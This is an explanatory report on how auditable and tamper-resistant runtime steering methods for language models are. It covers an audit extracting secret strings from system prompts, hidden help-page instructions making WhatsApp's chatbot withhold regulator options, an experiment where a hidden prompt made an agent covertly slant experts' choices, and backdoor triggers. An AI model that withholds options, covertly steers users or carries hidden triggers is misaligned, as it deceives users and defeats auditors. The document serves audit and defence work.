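# How auditable and tamper-resistant are the ways of adjusting a language model's behaviour at runtime?

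## What are the five ways to adjust a model while it runs, and what does an auditor want to know?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. For any passage, it computes how probable each possible next word is, and software builds an answer by picking one word after another. Training sets the model's weights, which are the numbers that define it. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) divides that training into stages. The developer first trains the model to predict the next word across billions of words of web text, then trains it further on instructions with good responses, on pairs of answers that people have ranked, and on problems with checkable solutions. Further training that starts from existing weights and changes them is called fine-tuning. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and every user gets the same ones.

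A company running a language model can push it towards different values while it is in use, using a system prompt, a conditioning token, a steering vector, a blend of fine-tuned weights, or guidance applied as the model generates each word. Some of these changes take seconds, and users have no direct way to tell that anyone made them. An auditor needs to know which adjustment affected a given answer and who could have altered that adjustment.

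For example, a hospital might decide that the assistant answering its patients' questions online should be more cautious about medical advice. It would still explain what a drug does, but leave questions about doses and drug combinations to a pharmacist or doctor.

### From a question to an answer

A patient asks a language model whether ibuprofen is safe with a blood thinner. Software first combines the question with any earlier conversation and any text the company places in front. It then cuts this input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed list. The model replaces each number with a list of numbers (768 or 1,024 of them, in the textbook's example) and passes these lists through its layers. Each layer uses its weights to compute new numbers, called activations, from the ones it receives, and passes them to the next layer. The weights are the same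 for every patient, while the activations depend on the text and exist only while the model is processing it.

Out of the last layer come the logits, one raw score for every token the model could produce next. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $p_i$ is its probability. Software then draws one token, adds it to the input and repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the next word after "So long and thanks for" is "all" with probability 0.44 and "the" with probability 0.33, so two runs on the same text can easily produce different first words.

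Because of that randomness, an auditor learns little from a single reply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reply about ibuprofen could begin in only two ways: "Yes", with a logit of 2, or "Ask" (as in "Ask your pharmacist"), with a logit of 1. The formula gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%. If the hospital adds 2 to the logit of "Ask", the percentages swap. But a single reply beginning with "Ask" is little evidence of that change, since more than a quarter of patients would have got such a reply without it.

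### Where the five mechanisms act

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu et al., 2025) sorts the ways of steering a model by what they change: its inputs, its weights or its internal representations (the activations). It is also possible to change the logits. Two of the five mechanisms change the input, and the other three change the weights, the activations and the logits respectively.

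A system prompt is text that the company places before the user's message to instruct the model. The hospital would write its policy in plain sentences, telling the model to explain medicines but refer questions about doses to a pharmacist.

A conditioning token is also part of the input, but it is a marker whose effect the model learned in training. To make the model more cautious, the hospital would replace the marker for normal caution with the one for high caution. This would work only if the model had learned to respond differently to the two markers.

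A steering vector is a list of numbers that software adds to the activations at a chosen layer. The activations $h$ become $h + \alpha w$, where $w$ is the vector and $\alpha$ is its strength. The hospital would need a vector for medical caution and would then increase $\alpha$.

Weight interpolation changes the model before it receives any questions. Someone fine-tunes a very cautious version of the model, and the company then runs a model with weights between those of the two versions, equal to $(1-\lambda)$ times the original weights plus $\lambda$ times the cautious ones. The hospital's change would be to raise $\lambda$ from 0.3 to 0.6.

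Decoding-time guidance changes the logits just before the model samples a token, as in the ibuprofen example. *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, a 2026 paper on contrastive decoding, uses a strength α at this stage to control how far a system prompt shifts the output. The hospital would raise the logits of tokens that a more cautious assistant would favour.

The last three settings are harder to audit than they look. Each is recorded as a single number, which seems easier to check than a page of instructions, but a strength of 4 can't be interpreted without the vector, the layer and the model it belongs to. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) points out that the choice of layer and direction is specific to a model's architecture. It also warns that disturbing the activations can damage fluency or reasoning, so a hospital that turned up caution this way might also get a worse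 assistant.

Prompts and steering vectors both add very little computation. Zhengxuan Wu (2025), in *On representation steering*, estimates that on a typical model with seven billion weights, handling about 4,000 tokens of text, a 100-token prompt adds 0.06% to the computation and a steering vector about 0.0002%. These theoretical estimates leave out decoding-time guidance, which can add much more if it needs a second run of the model for every token. The difference between a prompt and a vector gives a deployer little reason to prefer one, and an outsider timing the replies would have little to notice.

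### Who can change the setting

The developer trains the model. The deployer, here the hospital, runs it for users, who are the patients. The auditor is independent of them all and may work for a health regulator or an insurer. If the hospital rents access to a closed model over the internet, it can usually write the system prompt and not much else, and the developer controls any steering vector or blend. If the hospital downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, it can use all five mechanisms, and so can anyone on its staff with an administrator's password.

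Tampering can start in the chat window, at the server or with the weights. A patient who wants a direct answer may try to talk the assistant out of its caution. An employee or the hospital's management may turn the caution down at the server, perhaps because the assistant is sending too many people to the pharmacy. Anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the caution out of their own copy, but this affects the hospital's patients only if the hospital runs that copy, for example after downloading it from a public site.

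Existing safeguards seem to protect better against users than against deployers. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of governing models at runtime, such as output filters and signed records, against opponents with different positions and resources. Thirteen of the twenty were adequate against users with few resources, six against users with moderate resources, and three against users as capable as a state. Against deployers, the counts were nine, two and none. The ratings are one researcher's reading of the literature and vendors' documents, with no attacks run, so the exact counts deserve less weight than the overall pattern. The weaker protection against deployers is plausible because most of these safeguards run on equipment that the deployer controls.

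Ansari argues that people who hold the weights can remove any behaviour that training put into the model, while controls outside it, such as a separate filter or a limit on each account, can survive. A conditioning token and a blend depend on what is in the weights, so further fine-tuning can undo them. A system prompt, a steering vector and decoding-time guidance are additions to the model, so a person running a private copy can leave them out.

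### Why the declared setting and the setting in force can differ

The declared setting is what the hospital says its assistant runs with, such as a certain system prompt or λ at 0.6. The setting in force is whatever acted on the answer a particular patient received, and it can differ from the declared setting even if nobody lied.

The underlying model may change. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that providers swap in weaker or quantized models (ones with weights stored at lower precision) without notice when their systems are overloaded, and that third parties have little ability to verify when this happens. The paper does not report how often it happens, and its account of current practice draws partly on the contributors' own experience. Even a rare swap would matter to the hospital, because a steering vector fitted to one model may have a different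 effect, or none, on its replacement. Some services also route different questions to different models, so two patients on the same afternoon could get answers from different models under the same declared setting.

Ordinary mistakes can have the same result. A server may restart with last month's configuration, or an engineer may test a lower strength on a tenth of patients and forget to end the test. A declaration can also be true but incomplete. The hospital may use exactly the prompt it published while the developer applies a steering vector the hospital doesn't know about.

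Current disclosure proposals would cover some of these adjustments. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts what a company might tell evaluators about a deployment into tiers. The system prompt is in the lowest tier, and settings such as the sampling parameters, which govern how each token is drawn, are one tier higher. An evaluator could therefore receive the full prompt and still not know how the server draws tokens. Steering vectors and weight blends do not appear by name in any tier, though a generous reading of "inference-time settings" would include the vectors.

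Evidence of which setting was active also disappears quickly. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) notes that the activations and the assembled input exist only briefly and that operators rarely keep them. If a patient complains in March about an answer from January, the hospital may have the text of the answer and the prompt it meant to use, but no record of what the model actually processed.

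### What an auditor can reach

Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical case in which a financial firm's assistant, built on another company's model, begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has logs and prompts but cannot look inside the model. The model's provider can examine the weights and the training data. A regulator called in afterwards sees only what the assistant wrote, so it must reach a conclusion with much less confidence. If the hospital's assistant recommended a reckless dose, the hospital, the developer and the health regulator would be in the same three positions, and they could all investigate honestly yet reach different findings.

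An auditor's access is usually described as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but researchers use "grey-box" in different ways. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it for someone who has a deployment's logs and system prompts but cannot see the model's internals. Brundage and colleagues use it for partial sight of the model's operations, such as token probabilities or some of the activations. If an audit report describes the access only as grey-box, a reader can't tell whether the auditor saw the hospital's prompt. It is safer to list what the auditor could access.

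| Access | What the auditor has | What it can settle about the hospital's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only (black-box access) | Questions sent and replies received | Whether the assistant was cautious on the questions tried |
| Answers with token probabilities | The same, plus how likely each token was | Small shifts in caution, from far fewer questions |
| Weights and activations (inside access) | A copy of the model to run and examine | What a given vector, blend or prompt does in that copy |
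| The server itself | Logs, configuration and the files in use | Which model and settings the assistant was running |

An auditor who can see token probabilities can tell a 27% chance of "Ask" from a 30% chance by posing the question once. Doing the same by counting replies would mean posing it well over a thousand times.

An auditor with inside access to a copy of the weights can establish how cautious that copy is and still not know whether the hospital's server runs it. To find out, the auditor needs either access to the server or attestation, which is a signed statement from the hardware of which code and data it loaded.

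Brundage and colleagues found that, as of January 2026, outside auditors often had access only to the public interface, at the developer's discretion, and rarely if ever saw a model's internals. The developer's staff see the most, but *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that no single party has a complete view, and that outside researchers and users often encounter behaviour that controlled tests never bring out.

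### Four points of comparison

The hospital's choice among the five mechanisms depends on how transparent, reversible and verifiable each one is, and how easily users can bypass it. Each of these four properties can be scored roughly.

| Point | Good | Middling | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | People can see the setting and predict its effect from it | They can see it but need tests to learn its effect | They cannot see it |
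| Reversibility | Switching it off restores the old behaviour from the next answer | The company has to reload a saved earlier version | No earlier version survives |
| Bypassability by users | Tests find no messages that reliably defeat it | Skilled and persistent users can defeat it | Ordinary users can defeat it by asking |
| Verifiability | An outsider can confirm the setting in force without trusting the company | An auditor can confirm it with inside access or at the server | Everyone depends on the company's word |

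Transparency needs a separate score for each party. The hospital can read its own system prompt at any time, but the patient may not know that the prompt exists, even though the model receives it with the patient's message.

A test of bypassability should be one that a useless assistant cannot pass. If the hospital's model answered every question with gibberish, no patient could extract a dose from it. Wu and colleagues therefore rate each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it keeps to the rule, whether it otherwise does what the user asked, and whether it is fluent. They take the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero.

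A verifiability score holds only for a time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its system, and they want findings to expire automatically once the assumptions behind them fail. Any of the hospital's five possible settings could change faster than that. If an auditor confirms on Monday that λ = 0.6, a patient who asks about ibuprofen on Thursday is relying on either a record that nobody has changed the setting since or a fresh check.

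## How does a system prompt shift a model, and can users read it or override it?

The hospital can write its policy on caution in an afternoon, and those few sentences are then part of the input to every conversation.

### How the instruction reaches the model

A chat service stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user or assistant. The model takes in a single sequence of tokens, so software first flattens the list using a chat template, a fixed pattern that puts a marker before each message to show its role and another where the message ends. The hospital's policy comes first, after a system marker, followed by a user marker and the patient's question. The sequence closes with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, which the model then writes.

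Each layer computes the activations for a token partly from the tokens before it. The word "pharmacist" in the policy can therefore raise the logit of "Ask" at the start of a reply about ibuprofen. Mathematically, the model draws its reply $y$ from the distribution

$$P(y \mid s, u)$$

where $s$ is the system text and $u$ is what the patient wrote. Both are conditions on the same probability. A standard model has no separate channel for $s$, and the role markers are themselves tokens, which affect the model only because it met them in training. A hospital that ran an open-weight model with the wrong template could weaken its own policy without altering a word of it.

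The policy is easy to remove, since the next conversation can start without it. In a conversation already under way, the earlier cautious replies stay in the input and may keep later ones cautious for a while. Even so, a system prompt scores well on reversibility.

### Why the policy outranks the patient

If the system prompt tells the assistant to leave doses to a pharmacist and a patient asks for a dose anyway, the model cannot satisfy both. Under the intended ranking, which researchers call the instruction hierarchy, the system prompt outranks the user's message, which outranks anything the model reads in a document or a tool's output.

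Wallace and colleagues set out this hierarchy in 2024, after observing that models often gave a developer's text the same priority as text from strangers. They trained models further on examples where instructions conflict and the correct reply follows the higher-ranking one, which made the higher-ranking instructions harder to override. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) recount this work in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, and stress that models still have to learn the hierarchy and that the architecture does not guarantee it. They also cite two explanations from 2026 for its failures. One is that models infer who wrote a passage from how it sounds rather than from its role label, and the other is that models have no built-in separation between instructions and data.

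The hospital's policy relies entirely on the model's trained tendency to follow it, and that tendency is much stronger in some models than in others. An operating system, by contrast, can block access to a file whatever the user types.

### How often a user's request wins

Serpa and colleagues measured those differences in an audit called Nevan. It covered the 363 models listed on 6 October 2026 by OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. Each model received a system prompt containing a random 16-character string and an instruction never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, then tried to obtain the string through ordinary chat messages. An attempt succeeded only if the exact string appeared in a reply, so nobody had to judge whether a partial leak counted.

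The agent extracted the secret string from 296 of the 363 models, or 86% of the 346 it could test. It failed with 50 models and could not test the other 17, for reasons such as their producing only audio. About nine in ten of the successful conversations needed only one user message.

The newest closed models did much better. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 resisted capture, as did every OpenAI model from GPT-5.5 onwards. The researchers ran well over two thousand further conversations with the models that had resisted, which produced one more capture. But later releases were not always safer. GPT-5 resisted capture, while GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did not.

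The results for open-weight models are worse for the hospital. The agent captured the string from every Meta Llama, Google Gemma and OpenAI gpt-oss model it could test. If the hospital wants to use steering vectors or blended weights, or to give an auditor access to the model's internals, it will probably need an open-weight model, and it may then have to accept a system prompt that users can override more easily. This reading is tentative because the catalogue is not a random sample of models, and Serpa and colleagues did not design the audit to compare model families.

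A capture shows that a model followed a user's request over an explicit system instruction at least once. It does not show that the model would do so every time, that it would leak patient records or passwords (whose meaning might trigger other safeguards), or that it would produce harmful content. A model with no captures resisted the attempts that worked on the others, but it might still fail against one that nobody tried.

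So the hospital can't use the study to estimate how often a patient would persuade the assistant to name a dose. The rate could be lower than 86%, because developers train models to be careful about medical harm. It could also be higher, because most assistants are supposed to answer questions about ordinary doses, so a model may withhold that information less reliably than something labelled a secret code.

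A system prompt seems moderately hard to bypass on the best closed models and easy to bypass on most others. Serpa and colleagues advise companies to enforce critical behaviour outside the model, with fixed checks on its output. The hospital could, for example, hold back any reply that contains a quantity in milligrams. This check would sometimes block harmless answers, but it would work the same way however the model ranked its instructions.

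### Who can read the prompt

A company should not count on keeping its prompt secret. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, which publishes security guidance for software, warns developers against treating a system prompt as a secret or a security control. In a 2025 study by Ogundoyin and colleagues, cited by Serpa and colleagues, 92.2% of 14,904 customised versions of ChatGPT were vulnerable to prompt extraction. Public repositories now hold the extracted prompts of more than 30 AI products. A good test of whether something belongs in a prompt is whether it would embarrass anyone if it leaked, and the hospital's policy on doses would not.

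Extraction is less useful to an auditor than these figures suggest. Serpa and colleagues could recognise the string because they had planted it. An outsider who extracts a page of instructions from the hospital's assistant has nothing to compare it with, and the model may have shortened the text or made some of it up. Some companies also instruct their models to refuse requests for their prompts. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) quotes a prompt that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service suggested to customers, which tells the model to decline because its rules "are confidential and permanent". Neumann and colleagues conclude that a model's answers about its own prompt are unreliable, and that the parties involved cannot verify which prompts are in place.

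A model often receives more than one prompt. The hospital might buy its assistant from a firm that makes software for patients, and that firm might rent the model from its developer. Each of the three can add text. Under OpenAI's published rules, the platform's messages take priority over those of the companies that build on it, which take priority over the user's. Some services also add a memory of earlier conversations or let users record their preferences. According to Neumann and colleagues, each organisation in such a chain sees only the text it added, and the user usually sees none of the text the organisations added.

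If the assistant began sending older patients to the pharmacy more often than younger ones, the hospital could not tell why from its own prompt. The cause might be the hospital's wording, the software firm's, the developer's, or an untested combination of them. An auditor could find out by recording the complete input as it enters the model, so the system prompt gets a middling score for verifiability. For a rented model, however, the recording would have to happen on the developer's servers, and the hospital has no authority to give an auditor access to them.

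### The instructions in WhatsApp's help pages

Instructions can also reach a model through the documents it reads. Saltman (2026), in *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator*, reported that the help pages of WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, contained text that never appeared on a visitor's screen. Saltman founded Redact, which sells tools for deleting social-media content (KIberblick, *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen*, 2026) and so has a commercial interest in stories about accounts that are hard to delete. However, anyone can check the central facts using copies in the Internet Archive.

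Redact read 545 help pages and found 102 hidden blocks of text on 80 of them. Most were harmless, such as one explaining where to ask for a refund. But a block on the page about deleting an account instructed the AI not to recommend contacting any regulator or data protection authority to people who had lost their phone or number. WhatsApp's European privacy policy tells users that they may complain to a regulator. A block on another page instructed the AI not to cite privacy laws once a user had mentioned lawyers or courts, even if the user brought those laws up.

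Both instructions were still in place on 15 October 2026. By early on 18 October, WhatsApp had removed all 102 blocks. It told *WIRED* that the blocks were instructions for its support chatbot, that a bug had made them appear in the pages, and that it wanted its chatbots "not to offer legal advice". That last reason explains the block about lawyers better than the one about regulators, because telling someone that a regulator exists isn't really legal advice.

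A user who asked the chatbot about a lost account might have received a polite and accurate answer that left out one option, with no sign of the omission. Even an auditor with a full and truthful copy of the chatbot's system prompt could have missed these instructions, because they were in the help pages. An auditor of the hospital's assistant could miss instructions in the same way if the assistant looked things up in leaflets or web pages while composing a reply.

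### A slant that experts did not notice

WhatsApp's users were members of the public with no reason to be suspicious. Professionals working in their own field might be better placed to notice that an assistant favours one side. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports an experiment relevant to this, and *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, gives the details.

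*Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (KIberblick, 2026) describes an experiment in which 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that separates causes from coincidences, analysed data with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They had to recommend whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end an advisory programme. The analysis involved four choices of method, each with two defensible options, such as measuring crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. For each participant and choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent received the result through a hidden system prompt, which also contained instructions to stay honest and to change its view if the data clearly pointed the other way.

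Participants chose the option the coin had picked 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had made no difference. This means they chose a given option in roughly 86% of cases when the agent favoured it and 14% when it favoured the alternative, a gap of 72 percentage points.

The effect on the final recommendation was smaller and less certain. When the agent favoured a recommendation, participants were 17 percentage points more likely to make it (p = 0.069, above the conventional 0.05 threshold). But the earlier choices had already strongly influenced the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the four coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

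When participants explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated arguments the agent had given them and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, takes this as a sign that asking people how much they relied on AI doesn't fully capture its influence. A questionnaire to the hospital's patients would have the same weakness. If the prompt nudged them towards the hospital's own pharmacy, for example, many would probably say they had chosen it themselves.

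The experiment has limits. It used one task with synthetic data, the participants knew the method but not the subject, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had started. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, suspects that people are easier to sway on tasks that matter less to them, and describes this task as relatively low-stakes. A patient deciding whether to take ibuprofen with a blood thinner has more reason to question the advice than someone analysing synthetic farm data, but usually has less of the knowledge needed to do so.

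The researchers also ran the agent without assigning it a side, and KIberblick reports that it chose the same five options in 91% of those runs. An auditor who confirmed that the hospital's assistant had no system prompt would therefore have ruled out one source of slant, but not the model's own habits.

### What the wording does not settle

In Anthropic's experiment, disclosing the system prompt would have exposed the slant even to readers with no technical training. No other runtime setting is as easy to read. A pharmacist reading the hospital's policy could notice that it omits children, but nobody could notice that in the thousands of numbers in a steering vector. Lasser suggests that reading a company's system prompt might become the most insightful part of a compliance check, because it would show whether the instructions the company actually uses reflect its stated values.

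A reader can understand every word of a prompt and still predict its effect badly. Neumann and colleagues tested one reason for this, which is whether information appears in the system prompt or the user's message. They asked six commercial models from 2024, made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to write about 50 groups of people for different audiences. The groups were defined by religion, health, politics and similar traits. The system prompt identified the audience in some runs, the user's message did in others, and neither did in a baseline. Two further conditions hinted at the audience's identity by describing preferences and habits, in either the system prompt or the user's message.

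A sentiment classifier then scored how negative each description was. Write $s_{i,j}$ for the negativity of the description of group $j$ when the audience is group $i$. The measure of bias for group $j$ is

$$B_j = \max_i s_{i,j} - \min_i s_{i,j}$$

or the difference between the harshest and the kindest account of the same people. If a model described centrists identically to everyone, $B_j$ for centrists would be zero. Neumann and colleagues averaged this over all groups and subtracted the result for user messages from the result for system prompts.

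When the prompts named the audience explicitly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o varied their descriptions more if the audience was identified in the system prompt than in the user's message. The difference was 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.197 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.127 for GPT-4o. It was smaller for each company's smaller model, and almost zero for GPT-4o mini (−0.003). For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet said that centrists prop up economic inequality when the system prompt identified the audience as socialists, but described centrists neutrally, as people who borrow ideas from left and right, when the user mentioned being a socialist.

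In a second experiment, the models ranked four cases by priority in 40 scenarios, including access to healthcare. In one about organ transplants, Gemini 1.5 Pro swapped the second and third cases and answered in an imitation of dialect when the system prompt, rather than the user's message, described the user as Black. Across the scenarios, every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku moved its rankings further from the baseline when the audience was named in the system prompt than when it was named in the user's message.

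The prompts in these comparisons differed in wording as well as position. The user's message contained only "I am" and the name of the group, while the system prompt named the group and also told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". Some of the gap may come from that extra instruction, which more or less encourages the model to take sides. The models are two years old, and newer ones may respond differently.

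Either explanation makes it hard for an auditor to judge a prompt's effect by reading it. If position caused the gap, a reviewer who sees the right words in the wrong place will misjudge them. If the extra instruction caused it, one bland sentence that most reviewers would approve was enough to turn a neutral account of centrists into a hostile one.

The hospital might add a line to its policy saying that many of its patients are elderly, hoping the assistant will use simpler language. The assistant might do that, or it might start withholding explanations that an 80-year-old could follow. To find out, someone would have to ask the same questions many times with and without the line, on the model the hospital runs and with everyone else's prompts in place. They would have to repeat the test whenever the developer updated the model.

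## What is a conditioning token, and can an auditor know every token a model responds to?

A conditioning token works only if the developer has trained the model to respond to it, whereas a system prompt works on any model that follows instructions.

The developer first labels the training texts. For the hospital, pharmacists or a scoring program might grade thousands of answers to medical questions from 1 (reckless) to 5 (very cautious). Software puts a marker for the grade in front of each example, and the developer trains the model to predict the answer from the question and the marker. Once the model is in use, the hospital's server adds the grade 5 marker to every patient's question, and the model answers like the training examples that had that marker.

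In symbols, training looks for the weights $\theta$ that maximise

$$\sum_i \log P_\theta(y_i \mid c_i, u_i)$$

where $u_i$ is a question, $y_i$ its answer and $c_i$ the marker. Without the markers, the model would learn a blend of reckless and cautious answers. With them it learns to tell the two apart, and it keeps both. A model that can produce grade 5 on request can also produce grade 1, so the assistant's caution depends on who controls the marker.

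Conditioning tokens are older than chat assistants. Keskar and colleagues at Salesforce trained *CTRL* (2019) with codes that named the kind of text to come, such as a review or a legal document. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak and colleagues used an automatic scorer to mark text as good or bad, so that the model could learn from bad text but avoid producing it when given the "good" marker. SteerLM, also from 2023, replaced the single label with scores for several qualities.

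### Asking for a mixture

Newer versions let the company request a mixture of objectives. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) presents MAESTRO, a method that puts a sentence such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" before the user's question. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more compact form, with a marker for each objective followed by its share. Researchers call the list of shares a preference vector.

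Neither method needs examples labelled in advance. At each step of training, software picks a mixture, writes it into the input and lets the model answer. Separate scoring models (reward models) then grade the answer on each objective, and the model's reward is

$$r = \sum_m w_m r_m$$

where $w_m$ is the share requested for objective $m$ and $r_m$ is the answer's score on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a refusal scores 1 for harmlessness and 0 for helpfulness, while a full answer scores 0.5 and 1. At 80% harmless the refusal earns 0.8 and the answer 0.6, so training favours refusing. At 20% harmless they earn 0.2 and 0.9, and training favours answering. After many such steps the model's behaviour depends on the numbers in the prefix.

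MAESTRO also shifts the training towards the mixtures the model handles worst. The whole procedure took about nine hours on one data-centre GPU for a model with seven billion weights, so a hospital with an open-weight model could afford it. Lee and colleagues asked the trained model which animals one can hunt for fun. When set to 100% helpful, it listed some. At an even split between helpful and harmless, it added advice about licences and local laws, and at 100% harmless it refused to answer.

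He and colleagues add a second term to the objective, which penalises the model when its average scores stray too far from the requested shares:

$$-\max\bigl(0,\ \mathrm{MSE}(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{R}], \mathbf{p}) - \phi\bigr)$$

Here $\mathbf{p}$ is the preference vector, $\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{R}]$ is the average scores after rescaling, MSE is the mean squared difference between the two, and $\phi$ is the difference the method allows.

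### How closely behaviour follows the numbers

He and colleagues measured control with Kendall's tau, which compares settings in pairs to see whether a higher requested level of an objective produced more of it. Tau is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 if right and wrong orders are equally common. With two objectives, their method scored 1.00 across eleven mixtures, and again on four small groups of mixtures absent from training. In a separate test on another model, removing the penalty term cut tau from 0.96 to 0.56.

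Control got worse with three objectives. Tau was 0.83 for harmlessness, 0.65 for humour and 0.51 for helpfulness, an average of 0.66. A tau of 0.51 means that roughly a quarter of the comparisons came out in the wrong order. A hospital setting caution, plain language and brevity together might raise one and find that another had moved the wrong way.

Even a perfect tau shows only that the order is right. Going from 60% to 80% harmless makes the answers more harmless, but the percentages don't show by how much, and 80% on one model may not match 80% on another.

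The objectives' names can mislead as well, because what an objective means in practice depends on what its scoring model rewards. On one of Lee and colleagues' datasets, models set to put most weight on harmlessness refused to describe the health benefits of yogurt. The scoring model used in training rewarded those refusals, but a different harmlessness scorer penalised them. If the hospital bought a model with a "caution" setting trained on a similar scorer, turning it up could leave patients without answers about their diet. An auditor should ask for the scoring model as well as the list of settings.

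A setting of this kind is shorter and more exact than a page of policy, but its effect depends on the model's weights. Lee and colleagues gave a model trained to balance harmlessness against helpfulness a prefix about humour and helpfulness, a pair it had not trained on. Its answers varied over a range four to five times as wide as the base model's with the same prefix. If the hospital's supplier swapped in a model without this training, the server could keep sending "Be 80% harmless" with very little effect, and the log would look the same as before. Conditioning is therefore moderately transparent at best.

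### Who can set the marker

The developer decides which markers exist, since creating one takes training. Whoever assembles the input then chooses among them. If the hospital rents the model, this may be the developer alone, unless the service lets the hospital choose. If the hospital runs the model on its own server, an administrator can change grade 5 to grade 1 by editing one character. The change takes effect from the next answer and is just as easy to reverse. Removing the model's ability to respond to grade 1 is harder because it requires going back to a version from before the training.

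Patients should not be able to choose the grade, and reserved tokens can stop them. The developer adds an entry to the model's fixed list of tokens and sets up the software so that ordinary text never turns into it. If a patient types the marker's characters, the software splits them into ordinary tokens, so the model does not receive the marker it trained on. Developers can protect the role markers in a chat template the same way.

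This works only if the server treats its own text and the patient's text differently, and an operator can misconfigure that. An auditor with access to the server can check it by looking at which token numbers the patient's side of the system can produce. This is one of the firmer tests available for any of the five mechanisms because it gives a yes-or-no answer and doesn't require running the model.

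A setting written in ordinary words has no such protection. A patient can type "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and the server can't block those words without blocking normal conversation. The model has learned to act on sentences of that form, so a patient's version can compete with the server's, just as it can with a system prompt. The compact form used by He and colleagues is easier to protect because the developer could reserve the markers in front of the numbers, even though the numbers themselves are ordinary digits.

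Reserving a token protects the marker, but a patient can still argue for a dose in plain language. Both sets of experiments measured how well a model follows its prefix when nobody is trying to override it, so they provide no bypass rate to compare with the one for system prompts. Reserved tokens are probably somewhat harder for users to override than a system prompt, but that is a guess based on the design.

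### Why a declared list is not enough

Suppose the supplier tells the hospital that its model responds to five caution markers. An auditor can try all five and confirm that they work. Those tests don't show whether the model also responds to another phrase, such as one that makes it recommend one company's painkiller.

An undeclared marker can come from the same kind of training as a declared one. Security researchers call an undeclared marker a trigger, and say that a model with one has a backdoor. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a harmless example. The developers of Gaperon-8B, an open model, planted a nine-token Latin phrase during its first stage of training that makes the model switch from English to French. Someone who didn't know the phrase could use the model for years without seeing the switch.

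An auditor cannot feasibly test every possible phrase. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases, and testing them all at a thousand per second would take about 4,000 years. Some triggers also depend on meaning or style rather than a fixed phrase. For example, a trigger could be any mention of a particular year.

Even an honest supplier can't list every token a model responds to. Learned settings can spread beyond the ones a developer had in mind, as they did in the model that responded to a humour prefix without being trained on it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) found that planted triggers also often worked when parts were missing. In the smallest model tested this way, a single token from the trigger set off the hidden behaviour about half the time.

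### What cryptography rules out

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. In its example, a bank hires an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company can deliver a model that passes every accuracy test but approves any application that someone with a secret key has slightly altered.

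Their first result, for black-box access, is that the trainer can add to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) a backdoor that responds only to inputs carrying a valid digital signature. An auditor who can query both the original and the altered classifier cannot feasibly find even one input on which they differ, because that would amount to forging a signature. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most internet security already does. Some further training of the delivered model does not reliably remove the backdoor, since Goldwasser and colleagues showed that backdoors of this type can survive it.

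The second result is stronger but narrower. No efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored model from a clean one, even when the auditor has the full weights and the training data. The trainer tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from, and otherwise follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, and it covers two simple kinds of model, those based on random features and networks with a single hidden layer. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) summarises later work that extends results of this kind to image-recognition models and some deeper networks.

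The proofs mean that a clean test result cannot, on its own, establish that no trigger exists. They do not show that anyone has hidden such a backdoor in a commercial language model.

An auditor is better placed if the attacker can only poison the training data. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers triggers that enter a model solely through the labels on training examples. The model learns the rule for recognising the trigger from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and get a working copy of the rule. An attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. In experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion weights, the attack and the reconstruction both succeeded when the secret rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was not.

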